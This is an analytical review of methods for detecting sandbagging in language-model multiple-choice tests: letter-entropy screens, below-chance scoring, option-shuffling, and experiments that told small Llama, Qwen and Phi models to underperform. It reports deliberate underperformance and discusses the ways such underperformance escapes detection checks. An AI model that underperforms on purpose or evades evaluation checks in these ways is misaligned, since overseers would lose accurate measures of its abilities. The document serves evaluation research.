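*AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (2026), a study of reasoning models on the American law-school admission test, uses three separate checks. It compares the letter counts with an even spread, counts the questions on which five repeated responses all agree, and tests whether accuracy changes after the answer options are shuffled. On its own, the accuracy check would miss a model that always answers E. On a balanced test, that model scores at chance both before and after the shuffle, even though the option it chooses changes on nearly every question. Comparing the options chosen before and after the shuffle would detect this.

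The respondent who picks the longest option is harder to detect. It never reads the question, but its letters are perfectly even and all four of its columns match those of a respondent who knows every answer.

### Answering from the options alone

Some models can do far better than picking the longest option, even without seeing the question. In *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next*, Ovcharov (2026) tested models on a published exam for would-be appellate judges in Ukraine, with the four options shown but the question hidden. GPT-5.6 scored 51.5% on 8,128 questions, about twice chance. Its answers were spread almost evenly (24% A, 27% B, 27% C and 22% D, a normalised entropy of 0.997), so an evaluator looking only at the letters would find nothing wrong.

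On the same questions, Llama 3.1 8B answered A 92% of the time and had an entropy of about 0.22. A was correct for 29% of these questions, and Ovcharov calculated that the model's letter shares alone would earn 28.7%. Llama's actual score of 29.2% was also above chance, but only half a percentage point above this expected score, while GPT-5.6 scored 26.5 points above its own. So both models answered without seeing the question, but only GPT-5.6 made much use of what the options said.

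Ovcharov also separated models' letter preferences from their use of content by moving the correct option to each position in turn, on 400 of the questions. If a model ignores the options' content, its accuracy with the correct answer at A is just its rate of choosing A, and likewise for the other letters. Those rates add up to 100%, so the four accuracies must too, however strongly the model favors one letter. GPT-5.6's accuracies added up to 201%. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had a strong letter preference but also used the content to some extent. Its accuracy ranged from 12% with the correct answer at A to 65% at D, and its total was 143%. The total for Amazon's Nova Pro was 109%, which wasn't clearly different from 100%.

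The wording of the options makes this possible. In the Ukrainian exam, each option is a complete legal statement, and a wrong one may name the wrong authority or contain a phrase that no lawyer would use. When Ovcharov ran the same test on LEXam, another set of law-exam questions, the models scored at chance. Most LEXam options are pointers such as "i and iii", which contain nothing for a model to recognise.

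How much does this inflate ordinary scores? Raman, Lundy and Leyton-Brown (2025), in *Reasoning Models are Test Exploiters*, put the question to 27 models on 15 benchmarks. They compared each model's accuracy when it saw the options before reasoning with its accuracy when it had to produce an answer without any options. A fair comparison has to allow for lucky guesses. If a model solves a fraction F of the questions without options and would guess on the rest, it should score F + (1 − F)/k with k options. Raman and colleagues call the excess over this figure exploitation:

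E = (M − 1/k) − F × (k − 1)/k

where M is the accuracy with options. For example, a model with 60% without options should get 70% on a four-option test. If it actually gets 90%, its exploitation is 20 percentage points.

Models with more than about 50 billion parameters scored 30 to 40 points higher with the options than without them, before correcting for guessing, and the gap was larger still for reasoning models, which write out a chain of thought before they answer. Raman and colleagues found that in only about 23% of the cases where a reasoning model was right with the options and wrong without them, the model had worked out a slightly wrong answer and picked the nearest option. Grading may also explain some of the gap, since an automatic grader can recognise a letter more easily than a correct free-form answer.

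With the questions hidden, most models still beat chance, and the weakest reasoning model did better than the strongest non-reasoning one. Qwen3-32B, an open reasoning model from Alibaba, scored 13 points above chance. On MMLU-Pro, whose ten options should be harder to exploit, most non-reasoning models still got about 5% to 10% of the way from chance to a perfect score, which would be an accuracy of roughly 14% to 19%. A score a little over 10% on MMLU-Pro is therefore weak evidence that a model read the questions.

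In another version, Raman and colleagues replaced one option with a statement that no other option was correct. The statement was true for one question in k. This change reduced the reasoning models' lead over the other models from 12.6 points to 5.3 when the question was hidden. But reasoning models chose the replacement option 56% of the time, although it was correct only 25% of the time, and their written reasoning suggested that they often treated the task as a trick question. The researchers randomised the order of the options, so this preference wouldn't appear as a preference for any letter.

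People disagree about whether answering from the options alone is a defect. Balepur, Desai and Rudinger (2025) argue in *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers* that it sometimes takes skill. They showed 12 models only the answer options for 1,000 questions from each of three benchmarks, and all the models scored well above chance. GPT-5 got 55.7% on ARC, a set of school science questions with a chance accuracy of 25%. The researchers then read 180 written chains of reasoning from three of the models to see how the models chose their answers.

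Some of the reasoning was shallow. Gemini 2.5 Pro was given the options "car engine", "refrigerator", "frying pan" and "glass bottle" without the question, and chose the engine because it was the only thing that didn't belong in a kitchen. The hidden question was about exothermic reactions, and the engine was correct. When the researchers replaced the engine with a gas stove, which is also correct, the model chose the glass bottle as the odd one out.

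In other cases a model recalled facts, ruled out false statements or tried to work out the missing question. Given "oil", "coal", "trees" and "aluminum", one model reasoned that the question was probably about renewable resources and chose trees. When models guessed at the question on ARC, their guess matched the original in 83% of the cases they answered correctly and 9% of those they answered wrongly. Balepur and colleagues treat the written reasoning as soft evidence because it may not reflect how a model reached its answer, though it passed their three checks.

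Their argument seems right about the models, since a model that can work out a missing question must know some school science. But the benchmark was supposed to measure whether a model could answer the question, and the argument doesn't make the scores valid when a model can get the mark without seeing the question. The dispute hardly affects how to interpret entropy. Content engagement can mean reading the options, the question or both, and an even spread of letters is not evidence of any of these.

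### Lopsided answers from a model that knows

Cacioli's screen can flag a perfect answer sheet, because an accurate model's answers reproduce any unevenness in the answer key. For example, if B is correct for 60% of the questions on a four-option test and the other letters share the rest equally, a perfect answer sheet has an entropy of 0.80 and would be flagged. In the extreme case, an evaluator might forget to shuffle a dataset that stores the correct answer first. A perfect respondent would then answer A throughout and have an entropy of 0, and no measure based on that one run could distinguish it from a model that ignored every question and always chose A.

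Skewed answer keys are a practical problem. *PerSo* (2026), a test of how well models understand persuasion, includes a two-option task and reports how often models and people chose each option. The options were randomly ordered, but the correct answer was mostly second in the questions the human annotators saw. The paper therefore cautions that the annotators' uneven choices partly reflect correct answers. Tests written by language models may be especially prone to skewed keys. *Do Large Language Models Plan Answer Positions?* found that models from the Qwen3 and DeepSeek families tend to put the correct answer at B, and that Gemini models favour B and C. When asked for only the text of the answers, without letters, the models put the correct one first more often.

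Classroom evidence can also mislead here, because it pools many students' answers to one question, while response-position entropy pools one model's answers to many questions. Diener and colleagues treat a cluster of wrong answers as a probable sign of a shared misconception, and an even scatter as a sign of guessing. They support this with a standard mechanics test, where most of the wrong answers to the questions with the most clustering matched a misconception documented in interviews. Option C has the same content for every student answering a question, but its content changes across a model's questions, so a misconception about force can't explain why the model answers C to questions about contract law.

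### Scoring below chance

Forensic examiners have a well-established way to identify deliberate failure from the score alone. Tsuji (2023), in *Effectiveness of the forced‐choice coin test for detecting malingering*, describes a theft suspect who claimed to have an intellectual disability. Tsuji repeatedly showed him two small sets of coins and asked which was worth more. He chose the wrong set every time in more than ten trials. Someone who couldn't tell would have been right about half the time, and the probability of guessing wrong ten times in a row is about 0.1%. To be wrong that reliably, the suspect had to know which set was worth more.

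*A Retrospective Analysis of Rates of Malingering in a Forensic Psychiatry Practice* (2025) calls below-chance scores the best determinant of malingering (faking an illness or disability) on tests of this kind. Such scores are convincing evidence, but many fakers don't produce them. *Eliciting Response Bias Within Forced Choice Tests to Detect Random Responders* (Orthey, Vrij and colleagues, 2019) reports that in laboratory studies, 40% to 60% of fakers are caught and about 95% of genuine cases are correctly cleared. Around 45% to 50% of fakers suspect how the test works and mix right and wrong answers to score near chance.

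Orthey and colleagues studied 73 people who pretended to be red-green colour-blind and had to pick the green square from a pair 100 times. In the standard version of the test, the total score barely distinguished them from simulated guessers. Counting how often they switched between right and wrong answers worked moderately well, because people who try to look random switch about 60% of the time, while random guessers switch 50% of the time. A faker who always clicked on the left, like a model that always answers E, would also have scored about half because the green square's side was random, so the total score would not have revealed the pattern.

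The number of wrong answers needed to rule out guessing also depends on the number of options. With two options, a guesser has less than a 5% chance of getting five out of five wrong. With four options, it takes 11 wrong answers in a row to fall below 5%, and with ten options it takes 29, because a guesser is then wrong 90% of the time. Steffens, Steffens and Marcrum (2020), in *Chance-level hit rates in closed-set, forced-choice audiometry*, work out such thresholds for hearing tests. For 20 questions with four options, a score of 0 or 1 counts as below chance. A respondent who always writes C on a balanced key gets 5, well above that threshold.

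Steffens and colleagues' rule needs a correction before anyone applies it to a long test. It flags a score if the probability of exactly that score is 5% or less, but it should use the probability of that score or lower. Both versions give the same result for the 20-question test. On 100 trials with two options, however, their rule would flag a score of 45, even though a guesser scores 45 or lower about 18% of the time.

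Cacioli used the cumulative version in the pilot study, with 500 ten-option questions for each combination of model and subject. To allow for 12 such tests, Cacioli required a probability under 0.00083, which means 29 or fewer correct answers (at most 5.8%). A model that always answered E on a balanced key would get about 50 right, so this test has essentially no power to detect positional collapse.

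Testing for scores significantly below chance can also miss real avoidance. A model that can answer a third of the questions, but avoids the correct answers to those and guesses on the rest, has an expected accuracy of two thirds of 10%, or 6.7%. On 500 questions, it would score significantly below chance only about one time in four. With all 2,000 questions pooled, it would do so nearly every time. A score that isn't significantly below chance is therefore poor evidence that a model answered as well as it could, particularly if it could answer few of the questions.

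When the answer key is uneven, a reader can make the opposite error and mistake collapse for avoidance of correct answers. Cloe, the compressed model that answered A to nearly everything, scored so far below 25% on MMLU that a uniform guesser would have less than a one in ten million chance of doing as badly. But Cloe almost certainly wasn't avoiding correct answers. Its score should be compared with the score expected from how often it chose each letter, and it matched that.

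Even this comparison can mislead if the questions have been filtered. Ovcharov first removed the exam questions that Claude Haiku 4.5 often answered correctly with the question hidden. On the remaining questions, also with the question hidden, Haiku scored 20.4%, against 24.7% expected from its letter shares. The filter had kept the questions on which the option Haiku tended to choose was wrong, which was enough to push its score below chance even though Ovcharov had asked it to choose the right answer every time.

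## What do models do when told to perform badly?

Cacioli's pilot study tried to apply the logic of Tsuji's coin test to language models. If a model told to do badly scored well below chance, the score alone would reveal hidden knowledge. None of the three models scored that low. One concentrated its answers on two letters, and the other two mostly kept answering as before.

### The pilot study

Cacioli tested three instruction-tuned models from 2024: Meta's Llama-3-8B, Alibaba's Qwen-2.5-7B and Microsoft's Phi-3.5-mini. The models were quantised, with each weight stored in between five and six bits instead of 16. This lets a model run on an ordinary graphics card but loses some precision. Each model answered 2,000 ten-option questions from MMLU-Pro under four instructions, for a total of 24,000 trials. The instructions included answering normally, underperforming deliberately and giving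 the least likely answer.

Because the sandbagging instruction was explicit, the experiment measures how a model fails on request, not whether it would fail deliberately without being asked. Cacioli lists other possible causes of underperformance, such as fine-tuning, training that locks an ability behind a password, or a goal in the prompt that gives the model a reason to score low. Any of these might produce a different strategy.

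When three models were told to sandbag on four subjects, none of the 12 scores was significantly below chance. The whole approach therefore failed the plausibility check that Cacioli had set up the pilot to perform.

Llama-3-8B did change its behaviour, though. The share of its answers on E rose by 21.1 percentage points to 31.8%, and another 26.1% were F. Cacioli reports that these two letters, out of ten, took 58% of the answers, and that normalised entropy dropped from 0.977 to 0.793. The model favoured these letters regardless of where the correct answer was, so when the correct answer was at a preferred letter, accuracy rose by up to 33 percentage points despite the instruction to perform badly.

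Cacioli noticed this only after the planned test had failed, and labels the finding exploratory. Anyone who searches 24,000 answers for something unusual has a fair chance of finding it, so the result needed replication with the analysis fixed in advance.

### Two models that barely reacted

Qwen and Phi gave the same letter under the sandbagging and normal instructions on 62% to 88% of the questions. Two unrelated sets of evenly spread answers would match on only 10%. High agreement also limits how far a score can fall, because a model that repeats 88% of its normal answers can lose at most 12 percentage points.

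Cacioli's description, "largely ignored the instruction", fits the top of that range better than the bottom. At 62% agreement, the model changed its answer on almost two questions in five. The agreement rate can't show how many of those changes were attempts to comply. Some may have come from the new wording alone, since small models often change their answers to hard questions when the prompt changes in ways unrelated to the task.

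Researchers who use language models to simulate school pupils have also found that models can fail to perform badly when asked. They want a model to answer like a pupil of a given ability, so that they can try out questions before real pupils see them. In *"Act Like a 5th Grader" is Not Enough* (2026), a prompt told models to answer a reading test as a fifth-grade student in Norway would, and added that the student might not always be right. Real students averaged 68.7%, while the simulated students scored nearly 100%.

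*From Mastery Profile to Simulated Response* (2026) reports much the same for algebra questions from the SAT, the American college admission test. Across three models and seven baseline methods, scores stayed within 14 percentage points of the ceiling, however weak the simulated student was supposed to be. The problem may grow with ability. In *LLMs as Judges and Examinees for Medical Item Difficulty Prediction* (2026), more than 20 models played students of low, average and high proficiency. Their scores did not consistently follow the role, and the most capable models had particular trouble suppressing their knowledge.

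These tasks differ slightly from sandbagging. A model playing a weak student has to make the mistakes a weak student would make, whereas a model told only to underperform can make any mistakes, which should be easier. Still, the results make the behaviour of Qwen and Phi look fairly ordinary. Llama-3-8B's behaviour is harder to explain. It responded strongly to an instruction that Qwen, a model of similar size, hardly followed, and the pilot doesn't show why.

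An evaluator who ran only Qwen under the sandbagging instruction would find a normal score and a normal spread of letters, because Qwen didn't sandbag. The evaluator could wrongly conclude that sandbagging doesn't change the spread.

### Choosing the least likely answer

By contrast, asking for the least likely answer lowered accuracy to as low as 2.4% for Qwen and 3.0% for Phi. On 500 questions, that is 12 and 15 correct answers. A uniform guesser would average 50, and the pilot's threshold for a below-chance score was 29. A guesser would get 15 or fewer right less than once in 100 million tests.

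So the below-chance test works when a model avoids correct answers. Cacioli concludes that the models can deliberately avoid correct answers, called answer-aware avoidance in the pilot, but that telling them to underperform does not make them do it. Larger models might avoid correct answers when told to sandbag, and below-chance scores could then become useful.

The conclusion needs two qualifications. The first is that a model can find an unlikely answer without knowing the likely one. If a physics question asks for a speed and one of the ten options is in kilograms, a respondent can pick that option and be certain to be wrong without knowing the speed. Scores of 2.4% and 3.0% therefore show that the models used the content of the options, but not that they identified the correct answers and avoided them.

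The other qualification is that Qwen and Phi, the models that could score below chance, had mostly ignored the sandbagging instruction. Llama-3-8B collapsed, and there is no comparable evidence that it could have avoided correct answers instead. When Cacioli asked it for the least likely answer in the later instruction study, it scored 16.9%, still well above chance. Perhaps Llama fell back on E and F because it had no better way of doing badly. The evidence doesn't support the stronger claim that it could choose wrong answers by their content but used a shortcut anyway.

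### Does the collapse follow the letter or the option?

Cacioli calls the pilot's fixed option order its most important limitation. Each question's options always appeared in the order MMLU-Pro stores them, so option E in a given question always had the same text. If the weaker wrong options tended to end up at E and F when Wang and colleagues built the benchmark, a model that read every question and looked for a bad answer would also choose those letters more often. Its letter counts would look like positional collapse even though it was choosing by content.

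The second study, on option order, dealt with this by adding a cyclic shift. A shift of three places, for example, moves the option at E to H. The peak should then move to H if the text of the options had attracted the answers, but stay at E if the letter or its place in the list had.

Such a comparison is informative only if the model follows the sandbagging instruction and its letters collapse in the original order, creating a peak to track. Llama-3-8B met both conditions. Its accuracy fell from 38.0% under the normal prompt to 21.7% under the sandbagging instruction, and its entropy fell from 0.972 to 0.681. Qwen met neither condition and became a negative control, a case where the effect should be absent if the explanation is right. Its letters did not shift when it answered the same 2,000 questions under the same instruction, so neither the questions nor the instruction produces a peak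 at E in every model.

The study used the same three models as the pilot and again had 24,000 main trials. Llama answered E on 51.2% of the questions in the original order and on 49.9% after the shift. The peak stayed at E, and the other letters kept their shares too. This is strong evidence against the idea that badly placed wrong options in MMLU-Pro caused the collapse.

### The same totals from different questions

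The result of the main test, however, was "ambiguous" under the preregistered rules. The test measured how often Llama gave the same letter for the same question before and after the shift. A model would score 100% if it always followed the letter and 0% if it always followed the option, because every option had moved. Llama scored 37.3%, below the 50% threshold Cacioli had set for confirming a fixed letter rule.

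The model changed its letter on 63% of the questions but still chose E about equally often, because it switched to E nearly as often as it switched away. It answered E on about 1,024 questions before the shift and about 998 after it. Only 746 questions kept their letter, so at most 746 can have had E both times. The model must therefore have switched away from E on at least 278 questions and to E on at least 252 others.

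Two runs of 2,000 throws of a loaded die will likewise have almost the same totals for each face, although the first throw often differs between runs. If Llama had picked each letter at random in each run, at the rates observed in that run, its two answer sheets would have matched on about 31% of the questions. Both answers would be E about 26% of the time (0.512 × 0.499), and matches on the other letters would add five percentage points.

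The observed 37.3% is not much higher than 31%, so knowing Llama's letter in one order was little help in predicting its letter in the other. A respondent who never looked at the questions and drew letters at random in Llama's proportions would also fall well below the 50% threshold. A result below 50% is therefore evidence against a rigid rule such as "always write E", but poor evidence that the model was following the content.

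Unlike rolls of a die, Llama's individual answers did not depend on chance, because it ran under greedy decoding. If it wrote E for one question and F for another, something in the text caused the difference. The cause could be the meaning of the options, their length, or some accident of wording.

In one mechanism that would fit, the model scores each option by adding a fixed bonus for its letter to a bonus for its text, then picks the option with the highest total. Suppose the letter bonus is 2 for E, 1.5 for F and 0 for every other letter, and in each question one option's text earns a bonus of 1 and the others earn 0. The table shows two such questions before and after a shift of three places.

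| | Attractive text before | Answer before | Attractive text after | Answer after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question 1 | F | F (2.5 against 2 for E) | I | E (2 against 1 for I) |
| Question 2 | C | E (2 against 1 for C) | F | F (2.5 against 2 for E) |

In both orders, the model answers E once and F once, but the answer to each question changes. The letter bonuses determine the total for each letter, and the texts determine which question gets which letter. This example illustrates how the figures could fit together; Cacioli did not measure such scores inside the model.

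The 37.3% does rule out one simple explanation, that Llama wrote E on a fixed set of questions and answered the rest normally. In the pilot, E made up about 11% of Llama's normal answers. For E to reach 51.2%, the fixed set would have to contain about 900 questions, and all of them would keep their letter after the shift, but only 746 questions kept theirs. So whether Llama fell back on E on a given question must have depended partly on how the options were arranged.

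Cacioli calls the pattern a "soft distributional attractor". The attractor is the group of letters (E, F and G) on which the answers tend to settle, and it is soft because it affects the totals without determining each answer. The term describes the data well enough, but it doesn't explain why the answers settle there.

Research on simulated students offers a parallel. In *"Act Like a 5th Grader" is Not Enough*, a random guesser averaged only 37.8%, but the spread of its scores was closer to the real students' than the simulated students' spread was. This similarity doesn't show that the guesser read like a fifth-grader. *From Mastery Profile to Simulated Response* compares its method with a baseline that made errors at the same rate, and only a measure of where the errors fell distinguished the two. Totals can agree for many reasons, and finding out which applies requires comparing individual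 answers.

Cacioli also repeated the test with sampled answers, at a temperature of 0.7. At a temperature of 1, a model picks each letter with the probability it assigns to that letter, and lower temperatures shift probability towards the likelier letters. For example, a model that gives E a probability of 30% and splits the rest equally among nine other letters would write E about 43% of the time at 0.7.

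The repeat was worth doing because greedy decoding can inflate a mild preference. This time the preregistered verdict was "mechanism unclear", meaning that neither of the two tests Cacioli designed to identify the mechanism did so. The case for a letter preference depends on the totals, which the preregistration lists as supporting analyses. But these analyses were planned before the data came in, and they show a very large effect.

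### Correct answers still attracted the model

Accuracy by position shows that the content of the questions still affected Llama's answers under the sandbagging instruction. Its accuracy was 72.1% when the correct answer was at E and 4.3% when it was at A. If it had ignored the questions completely, its accuracy at E would have matched how often it wrote E, which was about 51% of the time.

Llama was considerably more likely to write E when E was the correct answer. It wrote E on 72% of those questions, compared with 51.2% of all questions. That difference is too large for luck, even though E was probably correct for only about 200 questions. If E was correct for a tenth of all questions, Llama must have written E on about 49% of the questions where E was wrong.

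Avoidance would produce the opposite pattern, because a model that worked out the right answer in order to avoid it would write E less often when E was correct. Even when told to fail, Llama was more likely to choose a letter when it was the correct answer. Its score fell because its preference for E, F and G was often stronger than this tendency.

Overall accuracy supports this reading. Llama would have scored about 10% by ignoring the questions, assuming a balanced key, but it scored 21.7% when told to underperform. The instruction cut its margin above chance by somewhat more than half, from 28 percentage points under the normal prompt to about 12.

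Llama's accuracy of 21.7% is higher than it would be if the model had answered a random subset of the questions normally and written E, F or G on the rest without regard to content. Those three letters made up 80.5% of its answers. If they normally make up about 30%, the model would have had to fall back on them for roughly 72% of the questions. Its accuracy would then be 10% on those and 38% on the rest, or about 18% overall. The difference is larger than sampling error would explain. Either Llama fell back on the favoured letters more often when it didn't know the answer, or the content influenced its choice among them. It is hard to tell which without the answers to individual questions, but in both cases the model's answers depended to some extent on what the questions say.

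The word "shortcut" is only partly accurate for Llama, because its individual answers depended on the content even though its letter totals barely did.

### A 14-fold difference?

Cacioli claims that the instruction changed the letters about 14 times more than the shift did, based on the ratio of two Jensen-Shannon figures, 0.386 and 0.027. The total variation distances suggest that both figures are square roots of divergences.

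The letter shares allow a more direct check. The calculation treats the normal answers as evenly spread, which is nearly true given their entropy of 0.972. It assigns 51.2% of the sandbagging answers to E, 17.2% to F and 12.1% to G, and divides the remaining 19.5% equally among the other seven letters. The divergence between the two distributions is then 0.157 nats (0.226 bits), and the square root of the value in nats is 0.396.

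The published 0.386 is therefore close to the square root of the divergence and far from the divergence itself in either unit. Cacioli gives 0.140 for the same contrast in the instruction study, and that value is close to the divergence.

It would be a mistake to replace the 14 with the 200 that comes from squaring both figures, because 0.027 is no larger than sampling noise would typically produce. A ratio with noise in the denominator depends heavily on the number of questions. With 500 questions, noise alone would typically produce a distance of about 0.07, and the ratio of the square roots would shrink from 14 to about 6 even though the model's behavior was the same.

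The letter counts are more informative. After the shift, E's share fell by 1.3 percentage points, or 26 questions out of 2,000. At least 530 questions moved into or out of E, and if each move was equally likely to go either way, a net change of 26 would be unremarkable. The instruction had raised E's share from somewhere near 10% to about 50%. Comparing that effect of about 40 points with one that may be zero is enough to support Cacioli's argument without a ratio.

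### The same model with two different entropies

The first two studies found different degrees of collapse in Llama-3-8B. Entropy under the sandbagging instruction was 0.793 in the pilot and 0.681 in the option-order study, although the questions were identical, according to Cacioli. The instruction study measured this entropy a third time.

| Llama-3-8B | Pilot | Option-order study | Instruction study |
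|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, normal prompt | 40.2% | 38.0% | 38.4% |
| Entropy, normal prompt | 0.977 | 0.972 | 0.971 |
| Entropy, told to sandbag | 0.793 | 0.681 | 0.696 |
| Answers on E, told to sandbag | 31.8% | 51.2% | 49.6% |

The two later studies agree closely, and both report 21.7% accuracy under the sandbagging instruction. The pilot's entropy differs from theirs by more than chance can explain. Even if each study had drawn a fresh random sample of 2,000 questions, two such entropies would rarely differ by more than about 0.03. In fact, the questions were the same and the decoding was greedy, so an exact repeat should have given identical answers.

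Something in the set-up must therefore have changed, but it is not clear what. A different wording of the sandbagging instruction can't fully explain the gap, because accuracy under the normal prompt also fell by about two percentage points. A change that affected every prompt could explain both differences, such as a new version of the software, a different question format or a different way of reading the letter from the response. The instruction study describes its collapse as matching both earlier ones and doesn't comment on the gap.

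In all three studies, E was the most common letter and entropy fell a long way, so the basic finding holds despite the disagreement. But it makes the exact values less reliable. In the pilot, E and F were only six percentage points apart, while in the option-order study E was three times as common as F. If some unrecorded detail of the set-up can change the results that much, an evaluator can't treat an entropy of 0.79 or 0.68 as a fixed property of the model, because it also depends on the prompt and software.

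The same measurement from several models that follow the instruction would help, but the first two studies have only Llama-3-8B, since Qwen and Phi mostly went on answering normally. For the instruction study, Cacioli replaced Qwen and Phi with Llama-3.1-8B, a later model from the same family as Llama-3-8B. It also collapsed when told to sandbag, but onto the letter G.

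## How does the wording of the instruction change the collapse?

The first two studies produced the collapse with a single sandbagging instruction. For the third, Cacioli compared six instructions to fail, ordered from vague to specific, on the theory that a specific enough instruction would make a model look for wrong answers instead of falling back on a letter. The most demanding instruction had the opposite effect. It told the models to work out the correct answer and then avoid it, and Llama-3-8B chose the letter I on 99.9% of the questions.

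### Six ways to ask for failure

Llama-3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B answered the same 2,000 MMLU-Pro questions as in the earlier studies, once under a normal prompt and once under each of the six instructions. On 200 of the questions, they also responded to four null prompts, which ask for a letter without posing an answerable question. There were 29,600 trials in total. Both models used greedy decoding and failed to give a usable letter at most 3 times in 2,000.

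The paper describes the structure of the instructions, not their exact wording. The vague instruction is adversarial but sets no particular task. The sandbagging instruction continues the earlier studies, and its wording in Cacioli's pilot included "deliberately underperform" and "Perform as if you were a much weaker model". Capability imitation means answering as a less able model would, so it overlaps with the pilot's wording. Direct inversion means giving wrong answers in a single step. The two-step instruction is to identify the most likely correct answer and then choose a different one. The last instruction is to choose the option least likely to be correct, which takes only one comparison of the options.

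In each cell of the table, the figure for Llama-3-8B comes before the one for Llama-3.1-8B.

| Instruction | Accuracy | Normalised entropy | Most used letter | Difficulty-accuracy correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer normally | 38.4% / 40.8% | 0.971 / 0.983 | B 14.4% / C 15.1% | none |
| Vague | 29.9% / 32.6% | 0.922 / 0.921 | G 23.2% / G 25.0% | −0.569 / −0.579 |
| Sandbagging | 21.7% / 22.3% | 0.696 / 0.597 | E 49.6% / G 64.3% | −0.371 / −0.363 |
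| Capability imitation | 14.2% / 18.5% | 0.530 / 0.502 | E 53.3% / G 72.1% | −0.180 / −0.289 |
| Direct inversion | 13.5% / 18.2% | 0.859 / 0.836 | G 32.7% / G 28.7% | −0.116 / −0.273 |
| Two-step avoidance | 9.9% / 12.8% | 0.006 / 0.202 | I 99.9% / I 87.4% | +0.069 / −0.007 |
| Least likely option | 16.9% / 18.4% | 0.803 / 0.621 | I 35.5% / J 57.4% | −0.168 / −0.219 |

Cacioli predicted in the preregistration that the vague and sandbagging instructions would produce collapse with no sensitivity to the questions, and that the two-step and least-likely instructions would produce evenly spread letters with clear sensitivity. A separate hypothesis allowed for a partial return to the shortcut under the two-step instruction. In the experiment, the letters were most evenly spread under the vague instruction and most concentrated under the two-step instruction, out of the six tested.

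As the instructions become more specific, entropy falls from the vague instruction to capability imitation, rises under direct inversion, falls almost to zero under the two-step instruction and rises again when the model has to find the least likely option. The six instructions rank in the same order for both models. If the two rankings were unrelated, they would match once in 720 times, but the models are closely related versions of Llama, so one would expect them to behave alike.

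A test across the six instructions found no significant trend in entropy (rank correlation −0.371 for both models, p = 0.47). With only six points, the test can detect little except an almost perfectly steady trend, so this result is weak evidence that entropy doesn't steadily rise or fall across the instructions. The comparisons between neighbouring instructions are much better evidence, because entropy changed by more than sampling error in every one, rising in some and falling in others. The largest change was the drop from direct inversion to the two-step instruction, 0.854 for Llama-3-8B and 0.634 for Llama-3.1-8B.

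Measuring accuracy alone would have missed the effect of the wording. Llama-3-8B scored 14.2% when imitating lower ability and 13.5% under direct inversion, but it put 53.3% of its answers on one letter in the first case and 32.7% in the second.

Cacioli also notes that both models' scores under capability imitation fell within a preregistered band of 5% to 20%. This is a weak test of imitation, because a model that guesses randomly among ten options, or always picks the same letter, also scores about 10%. A model could therefore pass without imitating anyone.

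The vague instruction changed the answers more than their entropy suggests. For Llama-3-8B, the total variation distance from the normal answers was 0.309, so at least 30.9% of the answers moved to a different letter, although Cacioli describes the disruption to the letters as minimal. The most used letter changed from B to G. Entropy barely changes with such a shift because it measures only how uneven the shares are, regardless of which letters have them.

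### Prompts with nothing to answer

When Cacioli asked for a random letter and showed no question, both models answered E on every trial. When the prompt specified only the answer format, both models answered I every time. The other two null prompts showed real options, one with an instruction to pick any of them and the other with a nonsense question above them. Entropy under these two prompts was between 0.907 and 0.960.

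A prompt with no question in it presumably stays the same from one trial to the next. If so, greedy decoding would produce the same letter in all 200 trials, however weak the model's preference for it, and the trials would amount to a single observation. The results that were all E or all I would then show which letter each prompt leads to, but not how strong the preference is.

When the prompt showed real options, their text changed from trial to trial, and so did the models' letters, even though the instruction to pick any option gave no good reason to prefer one. Varied options alone seem to be enough to spread out a small model's answers. This makes the near-total collapse under the two-step instruction more surprising, because that prompt also showed real options.

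Cacioli stresses that the two-step prompt and the format-only prompt led to the same letter, I, and takes this as a sign that I is the models' general default. The match is suggestive, but the random-letter prompt led to E, so the models have at least two defaults. A letter picked at random from the ten would match one of them a fifth of the time. The second model adds little confirmation, because it gave the same letters as the first on both prompts. The claim that two-step answers are indistinguishable from answers given without any content holds only for Llama-3-8B, since Llama-3.1-8B wrote a letter other than I on about 250 questions.

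None of the four answer sheets from the prompts with real options failed Cacioli's letter screen. This is the study's only estimate of false alarms, and it is very rough. Zero out of four is compatible with a true rate of around 50%, and neither prompt put the model under any pressure.

### What the difficulty-accuracy correlation measures

Cacioli also measures the difficulty-accuracy correlation, because letter counts don't show whether a model is still responding to the questions. This is the rank correlation (Spearman's ρ) between how hard a question is for the model when it answers normally and whether the model gets it right under another instruction. A negative value means the model still does better on the questions it normally finds easy. Cacioli treats any value within 0.05 of zero as a sign that the model ignored the content of the questions.

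The study defines difficulty as 1 minus the proportion of correct normal answers. Each model answered each question normally only once, so a question is easy if the model got it right and hard if it didn't. Correctness under the other instruction also has only two values, so the statistic compares two yes-or-no variables. *Measuring Dependence between Events* (Pohle, Dimitriadis and Wermuth, 2024) explains that Spearman's ρ is identical for such variables to an older measure called the phi coefficient.

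Let h be the model's normal accuracy, s its accuracy under the instruction to fail, and b the fraction of questions it gets right both times. Then

ρ = −(b − h × s) / √(h(1 − h) × s(1 − s))

The product h × s is the fraction of questions the model would get right both times if the two results were independent. The minus sign is there because difficulty rises as accuracy falls.

Cacioli doesn't publish b, but it can be calculated from the formula and the values in the table. For Llama-3-8B under the sandbagging instruction, h is 0.384, s is 0.217 and ρ is −0.371, which makes b about 0.158, or 315 questions. The model normally got 768 questions right. Under the instruction, it still answered 41% of those correctly, along with about 119 (10%) of the other 1,232.

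Repeating the calculation for every instruction gives a clearer picture than the correlations do. These percentages are calculated from the published figures; Cacioli does not report them. Llama-3-8B again comes first.

| Instruction | Accuracy on questions the model normally gets right | Accuracy on questions it normally gets wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Vague | 63% / 65% | 9% / 10% |
| Sandbagging | 41% / 41% | 10% / 10% |
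| Capability imitation | 22% / 32% | 9% / 9% |
| Direct inversion | 19% / 31% | 10% / 9% |
| Two-step avoidance | 7% / 13% | 12% / 13% |
| Least likely option | 25% / 29% | 12% / 11% |

The right-hand column shows that the models score near chance under every instruction on questions they normally get wrong. Nearly all the effect of an instruction to fail is on the questions they can normally answer, where accuracy ranges from about 65% down to 7%.

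A model that avoided correct answers would show the reverse pattern, with a lower figure on the left than on the right. Suppose Llama-3-8B had followed the two-step instruction perfectly, identifying the answer it would normally give and choosing at random among the other nine. It would have got none of the questions it normally answers correctly right, and one ninth of the others. Its accuracy would have been 6.8%, its letters would have been spread almost evenly, and ρ would have been about +0.21. Under the study's criterion, which ignores the sign of ρ, this model would correctly have counted as engaged with the content, but it would have been indistinguishable from a model that answered normally.

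Every correlation in the study is negative except under the two-step instruction. So both Llama models were still more likely to choose the right answer on questions they knew, under direct inversion and even when asked for the least likely option. They answered wrongly less often than someone who guessed or who deliberately avoided what they knew.

### A range that shrinks with the score

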